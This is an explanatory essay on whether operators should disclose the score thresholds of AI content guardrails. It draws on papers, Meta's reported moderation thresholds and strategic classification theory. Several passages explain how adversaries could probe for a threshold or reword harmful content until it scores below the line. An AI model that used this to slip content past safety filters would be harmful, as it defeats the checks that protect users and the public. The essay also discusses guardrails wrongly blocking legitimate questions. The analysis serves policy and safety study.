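# Publishing or withholding the thresholds of AI content guardrails

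## How a guardrail threshold works and what publishing it would reveal

Companies that run AI chatbots, image generators and online platforms use software to screen for content that breaks their rules. When this software checks what users send to an AI model, what the model returns, or both, it is called a guardrail. A guardrail is separate from the model and usually contains a classifier, a program that scores each piece of content for how likely it is to break a given rule. The operator sets a threshold score, and the system acts on any content that scores at or above it.

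A high threshold lets more harmful material through, and a low one blocks more harmless material. Operators who set the threshold are therefore choosing a balance between errors that affect other people. People disagree about whether operators should publish it. Publishing it would let outsiders see part of that choice, but it might also help someone adjust harmful content until it passes.

### From content to action

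Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, an article the benchmarking company produced with the chip maker NVIDIA, describes two places to put a classifier. An input guard reads the user's message before the main model does, and blocking the message at that point saves the cost of running the model. An output guard reads the model's answer, so it can catch a harmful result from an innocent request, such as an indecent picture that an image generator makes from an ordinary prompt. Some products have only one of these guards.

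In either place, the classifier returns a score, and the system compares it with the threshold and acts on the result. The simplest action is blocking. A platform can instead hide a post or queue it for human review, and a chatbot service can use a fallback, passing the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail from the Chinese company Alibaba that scores an answer as the model writes it. The application can then report the flag, interrupt the answer or redirect it.

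The practical effect of a threshold depends on what the system does with a flagged response. Lin and colleagues also tested a two-stage system in which responses flagged by PGuard went to a second, slower guardrail. On a set of harmless exchanges called Alpaca, PGuard alone flagged 0.215% of responses, while the two-stage system blocked 0.056%. Anyone who knew only the first threshold and assumed that every flagged response was blocked would have overestimated wrongful blocks almost fourfold. The second stage cannot catch harmful content that scores below the first threshold, because that content never reaches it.

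### The decision rule

Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, give the rule in full for an open-source guardrail that uses a language model as its classifier. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The first token that this model writes about a piece of content is either "safe" or "unsafe", and before writing it the model computes a raw number for each of the two. Let s be the number for "safe" and u the number for "unsafe". A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into a probability of "unsafe", which serves as the score:

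p = e^u / (e^s + e^u)

The system compares p with the threshold, for which Wang and Li use the Greek letter τ (tau):

If p ≥ τ, treat the content as unsafe. Otherwise, treat it as safe.

Suppose a message has s = 1 and u = 2. Then p is 7.39 / (2.72 + 7.39), or about 0.73. The system flags the message if τ is 0.5 or 0.7 but lets it through if τ is 0.9, even though the message and the classifier haven't changed.

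Wang and Li give 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as example settings, labelled low, medium and high. Elsewhere in the paper, "high" sensitivity means acting on weaker signals, which requires a low τ. An operator who announced a "high" setting could thus mean the strictest of the three or the most lenient, so a published threshold is useful only if the operator also publishes the rule for applying it.

Some guardrails have no explicit threshold. A model that writes the more likely of two words has a threshold of 0.5, even if nobody chose it, because the more likely word has more than half of the probability. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of a guardrail for a local linguistic context, describes guardrails based on language models in these terms. To estimate how its model would perform at other thresholds, the study uses the probability of the first token, much as Wang and Li do. Qwen3Guard instead has a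 middle label, "controversial", and the operator chooses whether to treat such content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Wang and Li, who offer a rival product, consider this a defect. An operator of Qwen3Guard could therefore disclose which mode it uses but would have no τ to disclose.

The value 0.5 is also the usual default where operators can choose the threshold, and it can be a poor one. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guardrails in Southeast Asian languages, measured performance across thresholds with F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that were right) with recall (the share of harmful content that the guardrail caught). Two specialist classifiers, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, had their highest F1 at a threshold of around 0.1, which sounds severe, and did worse as the threshold rose. So a score of 0.5 from these classifiers does not mean even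 odds that the content is harmful. The results of Gemma-3-it 27B, a general-purpose model without special training for the task, hardly changed with the threshold, and it flagged too much at most settings. The same published threshold would therefore tell a reader something different about each of the three models.

### Two thresholds and their errors

A guardrail makes a false positive error when it acts on harmless content and a false negative error when it lets harmful content through. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) gives an example of a false positive in which a user asks whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime under a particular article of the criminal law. The question is legitimate but contains many words that also appear in harmful requests. On a test set with 238 harmless items, one classifier without task-specific training wrongly flagged 85, and another wrongly flagged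 215. *TWGuard* notes from deployment experience that false positives can badly degrade the user experience and raise the operator's maintenance costs.

Raising a guardrail's threshold makes it flag fewer harmless conversations but miss more harmful ones. In an example with invented figures, a chatbot service handles 1,000 harmful and 999,000 harmless conversations and blocks any that its guardrail flags. At a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail flags 95% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones. At 0.9, it flags 80% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

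| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 950 | 800 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless conversations blocked | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of blocked conversations that were harmful | 9% | 44% |

Even at the setting with 95% recall, ten in eleven blocked conversations are harmless. Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones 999 to one, so blocking a small share of the harmless ones accounts for most of the blocks.

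Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 avoids wrongly blocking 8,991 harmless conversations but lets 150 more harmful ones through, which is about 60 fewer wrongful blocks for each extra miss. An operator choosing between the two settings should pick 0.9 only if they think 60 wrongful blocks are worse than one missed harmful conversation. The classifier can't settle that question, because the answer depends on what the harmful conversations lead to and who the blocked people are. Artificial Analysis similarly advises buyers to accept more of whichever error does less harm to their product. It recommends aiming for fewer wrongful blocks in consumer chat and creative tools, and fewer misses in clinical tools and child safety. The error that does less harm to the product may not be the one that does less harm to the public, and much of the argument over disclosure starts from that difference.

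Statistical recipes for setting a threshold contain the same judgement, although they look neutral. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives two thresholds for each classifier. One maximizes the Youden index, which adds the share of harmful content caught to the share of harmless content left alone. In the invented example the sum is 1.94 at 0.5 and 1.799 at 0.9, so 0.5 is the better of the two settings by this measure. Because the index adds shares rather than counts, and harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, one missed harmful conversation weighs as much as 999 wrongful blocks, a ratio few operators would write into a policy. The other threshold is the lowest score that any known harmful example received. It misses nothing in the collected data but takes no account of harmless content, so a single odd example scoring 0.05 would pull the threshold down to 0.05, however many harmless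 messages scored above that. It may also still miss harmful content that nobody has collected yet.

The choice of threshold also depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. If 10,000 of the million conversations were harmful, the same move from 0.5 to 0.9 would spare only about six harmless conversations for each extra harmful one missed, and many operators who preferred 0.9 before would now prefer 0.5.

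A classifier's measured false positive rate also varies with the kind of traffic. Lin and colleagues ran the same version of PGuard on two collections of user messages that they count as harmless. It flagged 0.37% of the messages in Alpaca, which consists of instructions, and 7.14% of those in WildChat, which comes from real conversations with chatbots.

### One service, many thresholds

The threshold described so far is a single number, but a working system may have many. PGuard, for example, sorts harmful content into 29 categories, each with its own threshold. It works from the internal signals of the language model it protects, so each model needs a separately trained guard with separately calibrated thresholds. Lin and colleagues published all of these thresholds. The table below gives a few of them for users' text messages, for the variant of PGuard that keeps a running average of earlier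 text. The columns are four models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

| Harm category | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-Flash | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous weapons | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Malicious code | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Drug crimes | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Phishing and social engineering | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Each guard has its own scale, so a message that scores 0.2 on one might score 0.8 on another. Calibration fits the threshold to the scale, so two guards with very different thresholds can flag much the same messages. The difference in the malicious code row therefore doesn't show that the guard on Qwen3.5-Flash is far stricter than the guard on the 122B model. Thresholds for different categories within one column are also hard to compare, since the classifier may be more confident about weapons than about phishing.

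The threshold also depends on the stage of the conversation. For malicious code on Qwen3.5-9B, the same variant has a threshold of 0.68 for a text message from the user and 0.81 for a text answer from the model. When images accompany the text, the thresholds are 0.10 and 0.25. With four stages and 29 categories, one guard on one model has 116 thresholds. The full published table covers twelve guards and has more than 1,200. An operator who replaces the underlying model has to retrain the guard and calibrate new thresholds.

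The OpenGuardrails software accepts the list of active categories and the threshold τ with each request, so a bank and a creative-writing site can run the same classifier under different settings. The classifier's developer may then not know which thresholds are in use, so a duty to publish them would have to fall on the businesses that choose them.

### What an operator could disclose, and to whom

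Publishing the threshold is one of several possible disclosures about a guardrail. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that a rule-maker has to decide which information to require, when, for whom and on what legal ground, not just whether to require disclosure. The options for a guardrail run roughly in order from the least to the most revealing about where the threshold is set.

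1. The existence of the guardrail. People learn that software screens their conversations or posts.
2. Its categories. People learn which kinds of harm the classifier looks for, such as PGuard's 29. Together with the rules, the possible actions and the routes of appeal, the categories make up the policy structure, everything about the guardrail except its numerical settings.
3. A notice when it acts. The person affected learns that a guardrail stopped the content, can rule out a technical fault, and has something definite to appeal against.
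4. Error rates. These are the rates of false positives and false negatives, which form an error profile when the operator also breaks them down by group. Operators can often calculate them only on test data, as Cofone and Strandburg concede, so the method of calculation has to come with the figures.
5. Individual scores. A user whose legal question scored 0.97 learns that the classifier was confidently wrong, and one whose question scored 0.51 learns that it was a close call. A person rewriting a harmful request could use the same score to see whether the last change helped.
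6. The threshold, or the table of thresholds. Next to an individual score it shows how far the content stood from the line. Alone, it marks a point on a scale that the reader cannot see.
7. The classifier itself. Anyone with the program can score any content in private and measure its errors on any test set.

Publishing a later item does not necessarily reveal all the earlier ones. Anyone can download the classifier Wang and Li released, but the download does not show which threshold τ a particular bank has chosen. An operator could also publish its threshold and keep the classifier secret, or publish error rates and withhold both.

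The audiences want different things from the list. Users whose harmless content was blocked want a notice, a reason and a way to object. The public, including journalists and researchers, wants to know how often the system makes mistakes and whom its mistakes harm. Regulators need enough detail to test the operator's claims, and they can receive it in confidence. Adversaries want to know what will pass so that they can game the classifier, which means changing content so that it passes but is still what the rule was meant to stop. They may also look for the threshold by probing, which means sending many inputs and watching the responses.

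Anything disclosed to the public is also disclosed to adversaries. Cofone and Strandburg treat disclosure to everyone as the gold standard, but accept narrower audiences for the most sensitive details, such as independent auditors, expert agencies and courts that keep the material under a protective order. In *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), data scientist Eli Talbert distinguishes more sharply between "audit transparency", which opens a system to regulators, and "operational transparency", which shows the decision criteria to the people the system judges. He considers operational transparency risky when those people have strong reasons and the technical means to exploit it. He still thinks people subject to an automated decision should know that an algorithm was involved, what general kinds of information it used and how to seek redress.

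These differences lead to three positions on publishing the threshold. Supporters of publication argue that setting a threshold means deciding whose errors count, so the people who bear those errors should be able to see and contest it. Supporters of withholding would show the threshold only to regulators and auditors, because people with a reason to game the system can adapt faster than the operator can revise the threshold. A middle position is that operators should publish the policy structure, and perhaps the error rates, but keep the thresholds and scores confidential.

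## The case for publishing threshold values

Supporters of publication want people to be able to contest an operator's choice of threshold when they lose lawful posts or receive threats and frauds that a classifier missed. They argue that people should be able to foresee how a rule will apply to them, that the rule should apply equally to everyone, and that the public needs a check on operators who might use secrecy to hide poor work. All three arguments are relevant to the case of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

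### Meta's thresholds after 7 October 2023

On 21 October 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had lowered its threshold for hiding comments from the Middle East after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October. Meta normally hid a comment as hateful only when its system was 80% certain that the comment broke the rules. After the attack, it hid any comment from much of the Middle East that the system rated 40% likely to be inflammatory. Soon afterwards it lowered the threshold to 25% for users in the Palestinian territories only. The US senator Elizabeth Warren set out the newspaper's figures that December in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

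Meta called these changes temporary, and the Journal reported that the company had taken similar steps in earlier wars and around the US Capitol riot in January 2021. Warren objected that Meta was holding Palestinian content to a stricter standard than content from the rest of the region and the world. In her letter, she also listed failures unrelated to thresholds, such as an automatic translation that inserted the word "terrorist" into Palestinian users' profiles.

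The percentages are easy to interpret if the scores are accurate probabilities, meaning that 25 of every 100 comments with a score of 25% break the rules. At a 25% threshold, Meta would hide all 100 of those comments, including 75 that are harmless by the system's estimate.

On the same assumption, a threshold also shows how heavily the operator weighs each kind of error. Let W be the harm done by hiding a harmless comment, and M the harm done by missing a comment that breaks the rules. If a comment has a probability p of breaking the rules, hiding it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × W, and leaving it up has an expected harm of p × M. An operator who wants to minimize the total harm hides the comment when leaving it up would be worse. The threshold τ is the probability at which the two harms are equal:

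τ × M = (1 − τ) × W, so M / W = (1 − τ) / τ

The table applies this formula to the reported thresholds.

| Threshold | Where Meta reportedly used it | Harmless share of comments just over the line | Wrongly hidden comments that count as much as one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Normal setting | 1 in 5 | 0.25 |
| 40% | Much of the Middle East | 3 in 5 | 1.5 |
| 25% | Palestinian territories | 3 in 4 | 3 |

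When Meta lowered the threshold for Palestinian users from 80% to 25% over about two weeks, the weight given to missing a hateful comment rose twelvefold, from a quarter of the weight given to wrongly hiding a comment to three times that weight. Meta may have had good reason, since a hateful comment can do more damage during a war. Supporters of publication can accept that and still want the company to defend the change in public.

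The harmless shares in the table apply only to comments right at the threshold, and many hidden comments score well above it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 comments score above 80%, and 180 of them break the rules. Another 400 score between 40% and 80%, and 232 of those break the rules. A further 600 score between 25% and 40%, and 192 of those break the rules. A threshold of 80% then hides 20 harmless comments, a threshold of 40% hides 188, and a threshold of 25% hides 596, about half of all the comments it hides. Lowering the threshold from 40% to 25% hides 192 more comments that break the rules and 408 more harmless ones.

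These calculations all assume accurate probabilities, which many classifiers don't produce. If Meta's classifier scored Palestinian Arabic too low, a comment scored at 25% might have been 60% likely to break the rules. If it scored the dialect too high, more than three in four comments at the threshold were harmless. Outsiders who know the threshold can at least ask the company a precise question, such as what share of the comments scored between 25% and 30% broke the rules when a person checked them.

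### Rules that people can foresee

International human rights law has a requirement of legality, under which a government's restrictions on speech must be accessible to the public and clear enough for people to know what they may and may not say. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to hear appeals against its moderation decisions, applied this requirement to Meta in its *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision of December 2023.

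An Instagram user posted a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City, showing people, including children, lying injured or lifeless on the ground. Meta's automated system removed the video under the company's policy on violent and graphic content. It also rejected the user's appeal, because the classifier had "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. Nobody at Meta reviewed the video at either stage.

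After the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta said it couldn't tell whether the video showed internal organs, which the policy prohibited. It added that a video shared to raise awareness should have stayed up behind a warning screen either way, and restored the post.

The decision disclosed that Meta had lowered the classifier's threshold after 7 October for content from Israel and Gaza, in all languages, and had not restored the earlier threshold by 11 December. The decision gives neither the old value nor the new one. The Wall Street Journal's figures don't supply these values, because they describe a filter for comments, while the decision concerns a classifier for violent and graphic content.

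The user therefore could not know whether the same video would have stayed up on 6 October. If the classifier's confidence score for the video met Meta's normal threshold, lowering the threshold made no difference. The Oversight Board thought the lower threshold might have contributed to the mistake. With both thresholds and the video's score, the user could have checked whether the change caused the removal and, if so, appealed on that ground.

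Meta publicly announced temporary reductions in its thresholds on 13 October 2023, as Human Rights Watch noted in a report that December on the removal of content about Palestine. The reductions applied to borderline content that Meta wanted to avoid recommending to users. A reader who learns only that a threshold has fallen can't tell whether it fell from 80% to 75% or from 80% to 25%. By the formula above, the smaller cut raises the relative weight of a miss by a third, and the larger one multiplies it by twelve. This is the main reason supporters want the number as well as a description of the policy.

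People who knew the threshold would learn that borderline posts had become riskier, by how much and for how long. They still couldn't predict what would happen to a particular post, because they wouldn't know what score the classifier would give it. A journalist could respond by blurring the wounds in a video before posting it. Cofone and Strandburg distinguish this kind of response from gaming, since a person who changes legitimate content so that the system stops misclassifying it is correcting the system's error.

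A threshold also resembles a court's standard of proof. Defendants can't calculate how a jury will see the evidence, but they know how sure the jury has to be, and citizens can argue about whether that standard is right. Cofone and Strandburg cite the criminal law principle that it is better to let ten guilty people go free than to punish one innocent person. In the formula above, that ratio corresponds to a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%. Losing a comment is a much lighter penalty than prison, so a lower threshold for comments can be reasonable, but the comparison supports publishing the threshold whatever its level.

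The Oversight Board did not take the argument as far as asking Meta to publish threshold values. It applied the requirement of legality to the wording of Meta's policy, whose ban on visible organs made no exception for videos meant to raise awareness. It also urged Meta to tell users when software had acted on their content. It wanted figures on how many automated removals Meta makes under each policy and what proportion it reverses after human review.

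### Equal treatment

Under the reported settings, a comment with a score of 30% stayed up if its author was in London but disappeared if its author was in Ramallah. The written rules were the same in both places, so reading them would not reveal this difference. The Oversight Board holds that restrictions on expression must not discriminate by nationality, ethnicity, religion or political opinion. It had already raised concerns that Meta's mistakes in Israel and the Palestinian territories might affect some groups more than others. Meta then commissioned a review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which found instances of unintentional bias that affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently. The review covered events in May 2021, so it did not assess the effects of the October 2023 thresholds.

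Different thresholds can have an innocent explanation. Just as each guard in PGuard has its own scale, one classifier's scores may mean different things in different dialects. If Meta's classifier gave unusually low scores to hateful comments in Palestinian Arabic, a threshold of 80% would have missed more of them than it missed elsewhere. A lower threshold might have brought the error rates closer together. But a single threshold for everyone can produce very unequal results. If a classifier mistakes common religious phrases for threats, people who use those phrases lose more harmless comments than others do at any threshold.

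Publishing the thresholds would show a difference in treatment without showing whether it was justified. Supporters can reply that Meta would at least have had to justify the difference once people knew about it. Doing so would have required the error rates for each group, but according to Human Rights Watch, Meta published no error rates for its automated moderation.

Reports from users are a poor substitute for those figures. Human Rights Watch asked the public for cases of censorship from any viewpoint on Israel and Palestine, and documented 1,050 in October and November 2023. Meta had suppressed peaceful support for Palestine in 1,049 of them and removed support for Israel in one. The organization cautions that this split may not match the overall pattern, because the cases came largely from people who answered its call. Readers also can't tell from the count how many of the posts would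 have stayed up under the normal thresholds. Some of the cases had other causes, such as Meta's broad ban on praising organizations it has designated as dangerous.

### A check on the operator

Cofone and Strandburg base their argument on the principal-agent problem in economics rather than on a right to free expression. In this problem, one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) but has its own interests and knows things the principal can't observe. A homeowner who hires a builder, for example, can't see what is behind the plaster. Cofone and Strandburg treat the people who design and run automated decision systems as the agents and the public as the principal. The public sees the decisions, but not how much work went into avoiding mistakes or which mistakes the operator chose to tolerate.

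Agents in this position can shirk by doing too little to make the system accurate, because nobody can tell how much better it could be. They can also focus on the errors that would attract blame and neglect the others. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of an official who worries more about releasing a defendant who reoffends than about detaining many who would not have. Automating the decision doesn't remove the temptation, because someone still has to choose the data and the criteria. Amazon trained its applicant-screening software on its own past hiring, which had favoured men, so the bias moved from individual decisions into the design of the system.

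A secret threshold gives a moderation service an easy way to shirk. Training a better classifier for an Arabic dialect or hiring more reviewers takes money and time, while lowering a threshold takes almost none. Any of these measures can reduce the hateful comments that journalists and politicians find and complain about. Lowering the threshold also removes more harmless comments, but most readers never learn that those existed. Meta told Human Rights Watch that its temporary measures could inadvertently limit harmless or even helpful content, and that it couldn't always review everything during a conflict. Neither admission proves that Meta was shirking, because a company doing its best in a sudden crisis could have said the same things as one that had neglected its Arabic moderation for years.

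Operators also have a self-interested reason to withhold information, because disclosure may bring them lawsuits, embarrassment and less freedom to act, while most of the benefits go to other people. Cofone and Strandburg therefore expect operators to exaggerate the risk of gaming, even when some risk exists. An operator that wants to hide poor work also has an incentive to cite gaming as its reason for secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that operators shouldn't be the ones to decide what to disclose, and that an operator with suspicious patterns of error should have to justify its secrecy.

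Meta's treatment of suspected fraud shows how a company can be tempted to set a high threshold. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described a cache of internal Meta documents in an article that appears on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems predicted with at least 95% certainty that the advertiser was committing fraud. Meta let likely fraudsters below that threshold keep advertising but charged them more.

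If those scores were accurate probabilities, nine in ten advertisers with a score of 90% were fraudsters, and Meta kept selling them advertisements. If the only options were banning and doing nothing, a 95% threshold would imply that one wrongful ban is as bad as 19 missed fraudsters. That calculation leaves out the higher prices, which were meant to make fraud less profitable. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that tests of the scheme had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

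The two kinds of error also cost Meta different amounts. When it bans an honest advertiser, it loses a paying customer, but when it misses a fraudster, it keeps the customer and its users lose money. One document put Meta's income from advertisers with clear signs of fraud at about $7 billion a year. According to another, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue in the first half of 2025, or about $135 million. Stone said this figure was not a hard limit and that the documents gave a selective view of the company's work against fraud. The Reuters article shows that Meta had a financial reason to prefer a high threshold, but it does not establish that the company chose 95% to protect its revenue.

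Meta reportedly required 95% certainty before banning a paying advertiser and 25% before hiding a Palestinian user's comment. Some difference makes sense, because a ban is a much more serious penalty than the loss of one comment. The public could not ask whether the seriousness of the penalty explains all of the difference until journalists had obtained both numbers.

Cofone and Strandburg also suggest checking whether an operator's fear of gaming fits its behaviour. If a system already lets through many people it should have stopped, its operator doesn't seem very worried about that kind of error, and gaming only adds more of it. Meta would have had trouble passing this check if it had said it kept the 95% threshold secret because fraudsters might exploit it. An operator can still show that its concern is real, for instance with evidence that disclosure would cause a lot of new fraud.

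Their argument does not extend to publishing every threshold, however. They would have operators first disclose error profiles and the distribution of decisions across groups. They accept confidential disclosure for the most sensitive details, and they concede that a secret system that people could game is sometimes the best available, because a sufficiently accurate one that people couldn't game would be too difficult or expensive to build. Supporters of publishing thresholds therefore need to show that the public would learn something from them that error rates and a confidential audit would not provide.

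### Whether private companies owe the public an account

Opponents of mandatory disclosure can argue that Meta is a private company whose users agreed to its terms of service and can leave if they dislike its moderation. They can compare it to a newspaper, which doesn't have to explain how sure its editor must be that a reader's letter is libellous before rejecting it.

Supporters reply that a very large platform has a kind of power over public speech that a single newspaper lacks. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports on workshops with 33 people who work on content moderation in technology companies and civil society. They agreed that good moderation is transparent and accountable, among other qualities, and that companies fail to achieve this. Blackwell argues that these companies have considerable power over public discourse with little accountability for how they use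 it, and that their commercial incentives conflict with users' safety. A person who leaves a platform loses the audience there. This matters most in a place like Gaza in late 2023, where outside journalists had little access and residents' posts were an important source of news.

The Oversight Board relies on a similar argument. It quotes a United Nations expert on freedom of expression, who accepts that companies don't have the obligations of governments but thinks their impact requires them to consider the same kinds of questions. The Board is also interpreting commitments that Meta made voluntarily. Human Rights Watch adds that Meta has endorsed the Santa Clara Principles, which call on companies to explain how they detected, evaluated and removed content. Neither text specifically requires a company to publish its thresholds, and a company that had made no such promises could ignore both.

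The principal-agent argument also needs some further support here. Cofone and Strandburg treat private companies as agents of the public when those companies make decisions about jobs, housing, education and credit. In those fields, discrimination and consumer protection laws already give companies duties to the public. Cofone and Strandburg do not include speech moderation among their examples, and they acknowledge that the proper extent of such duties is contentious. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives platforms some transparency duties. In the United States, as Blackwell notes, the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits what the government can require, so anyone who extends the argument to moderation there has to rely mainly on the platforms' power.

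That reply is weaker for an AI assistant than for a social network. When Instagram hides a comment, it comes between a speaker and people who might have wanted to listen, whereas a guardrail that blocks a chatbot request does not keep the user's words from an audience. The user can still publish the same words elsewhere, look for the answer in a library or ask a competing assistant, and switching assistants does not mean giving up a network of friends and followers. The company can also argue that the assistant's answers are its own product, and that declining to supply one differs from silencing a customer.

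The difference shrinks when people depend on one assistant for information. Freedom of expression includes the freedom to seek and receive information, as the Oversight Board points out, and a guardrail that blocks lawful questions about medicine or criminal law restricts that freedom. Switching to a competitor helps little if the main services all use similar guardrails, or if a school or employer allows only one of them.

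Equal treatment also matters for assistants, because a guardrail that wrongly blocks one dialect more often than another gives some customers worse service for the same price. The principal-agent argument applies most directly when an organization uses an assistant to make decisions about people, such as when a benefits office lets a chatbot handle claims. Cofone and Strandburg explicitly include language models that produce decisions or recommendations as text. If the chatbot's guardrail blocks a claimant's description of domestic violence because it resembles a threat, the claimant may lose money they are legally entitled to and has no other office to ask. The case for publishing the threshold is then at least as strong as it is for a social network.

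## The case for withholding threshold values

People who would withhold thresholds can accept that choosing one means deciding whose losses count. But they doubt that an operator can tell the public the number without also telling people who want to evade the guardrail. An operator can give a regulator the threshold in confidence, but once it publishes the number, spammers, fraudsters and would-be poisoners can see it too, and the operator can't take it back.

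Supporters of withholding also point out that attack is easier than defence, because the operator has to screen every message, while someone who wants instructions for making a poison needs to get them only once. Suppose, with invented figures, that a guardrail stops 99% of such requests and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. The operator may notice the failed attempts, though, and close the account. Someone who knows the threshold may need fewer attempts, which gives the operator fewer chances to notice.

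When adversaries adjust to a published threshold, the operator can move it, but first has to test how much harmless content the new setting would block. If the operator must publish the new threshold too, adversaries only have to adjust again.

### How people respond to a published line

Computer scientists study this problem under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant studies it and may then change the input before Jury classifies it. Every change takes money or effort. Jury wants to judge the original input correctly, while Contestant wants to be accepted with as little money or effort as possible. For example, a school might learn that children from homes with many books do well, and start admitting pupils on that basis. Parents could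 then buy books that nobody reads to get their children admitted.

In the model, Contestant looks for the change that would win acceptance with the least effort, and makes it only if acceptance is worth more than that effort. Suppose a guardrail passes content that scores below 0.70. Rewording a message takes the sender 1 unit of effort for each 0.01 reduction in its score, and passing is worth 10 units. A sender whose harmful message scores 0.75 can get it just under the threshold with about 5 units of effort, so rewording is worthwhile. A sender whose message scores 0.85 would need about 15 units, and gives up. Publishing the threshold therefore lets through harmful content that originally scored up to about 0.80.

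An operator who expects this can publish a threshold of 0.60 instead. Rewording content that scores 0.70 or more so that it passes then takes at least 10 units of effort, so its senders don't reword it. The table shows what happens to content at four original scores if passing is worth 10 units of effort to every sender.

| Original score | Secret line at 0.70, nobody rewords | Published line at 0.70 | Published line at 0.60 |
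|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 0.65 | Passes | Passes | Passes after 5 units of rewording |
| 0.75 | Fails | Passes after 5 units of rewording | Fails |
| 0.85 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The published threshold of 0.60 produces the same decisions as the secret threshold of 0.70, but people whose content scores between 0.60 and 0.70 now have to reword it to pass. Most of them may be harmless. If 1,000 harmless messages are spread evenly over that range, their senders spend a total of about 5,000 units on rewording. Harmless users may also care less about passing than adversaries do. If passing is worth only 4 units to them, those scoring above 0.64 give up, so the guardrail blocks about 600 harmless messages and the senders of the other 400 spend about 800 units on rewording. Cofone and Strandburg, who are sceptical of most claims about gaming, agree that gaming wastes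 the effort of the people who adapt and makes decisions worse.

The size of the adjustment depends on how much adversaries want to pass. Let V be the value of passing and k the cost of lowering the score by 0.01. To have the effect of a line at L, the operator has to publish a line at

L − 0.01 × V / k

With L at 0.70 and k at 1, the published line is 0.60 when V is 10, 0.40 when V is 30, and zero when V is 70, at which point the guardrail blocks everything. So an operator can't make up for publication by being stricter if its adversaries are determined enough.

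Withholding the threshold can deter senders from rewording a message to get it past the guardrail, because they don't know how much rewording is enough. Suppose a sender whose message scores 0.75 knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be 0.50, 0.60 or 0.70. Using 5 units on rewording gives a one in three chance of passing, worth 3.3 units on average. Using 15 gives a two in three chance, worth 6.7, and using 25 guarantees a pass, worth 10. Each option takes more than it returns on average, so the sender gives up, even though the threshold is actually 0.70 and 5 units would have been enough to gain 10.

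That calculation allows the sender only one attempt, but people who can keep trying may find the threshold by probing. It also assumes that senders can see their own scores. In Hardt and colleagues' model, the player called Contestant sees the whole classifier, whereas someone who learns only that a chatbot's threshold is 0.70 can't tell whether a draft scores 0.65 or 0.95. The example therefore overstates the harm of publishing a threshold alone. It is more accurate when adversaries can also obtain the classifier or its scores.

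Hardt and colleagues wanted classifiers that stay accurate after publication. They called secrecy "not a robust solution" because information leaks and outsiders can learn from a system's decisions, though they allowed that some cases might need it. They tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using an estimate of how much a spammer would lose by making each change. For instance, a spammer who wants to spread a link to malicious software defeats that purpose by removing the link. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers gamed only a little and the estimated losses were partly wrong. Because spammers could game the standard classifier, the test doesn't show that a published classifier does as well as a secret one.

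Finding the right adjustment can also be much harder than subtracting 0.10. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for situations where the cost of a change has a simple structure, as in the invented example. Without that structure, they prove that even getting close to the best published classifier is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it in a reasonable time for every large problem. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method always finds even a classifier that no small change would improve. These results concern the worst cases, and an operator may do well enough with trial and error. Still, the results weaken the suggestion that operators could simply publish their settings and calculate adjustments to offset the consequences.

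### The tax-audit precedent

Governments already keep some selection rules secret for this reason. Kroll, Huey and colleagues write in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that the rules for choosing tax returns to audit, or airline passengers to search, "may need to be partly opaque". A tax agency may look for features of a return that have often accompanied evasion. If it published the list, evaders would remove those features from their returns, and the list would stop being useful.

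US law protects this kind of secrecy. Under section 6103(b)(2) of the Internal Revenue Code, no law requires the government to disclose the standards it uses to select tax returns for audit, or the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. The IRS applies this rule to individual scores too. *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure* (2019), an IRS e-mail giving legal advice about a request for evidence, treats the DIF score used to flag returns as one of the protected standards.

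Audit selection resembles a guardrail in that software scores many cases, most of them innocent, and some of the people scored would pay to learn how to stay below the threshold. But being selected for an audit doesn't settle what a taxpayer owes. The taxpayer can produce receipts, and the examiner has to apply tax law, which is public. When a guardrail blocks a message, the decision is usually final, and the user may have no one to appeal to. Secret criteria are easier to justify when they only determine who gets a closer look than when they determine the outcome. The precedent therefore fits a guardrail that sends flagged content to a human reviewer better than one that blocks it outright.

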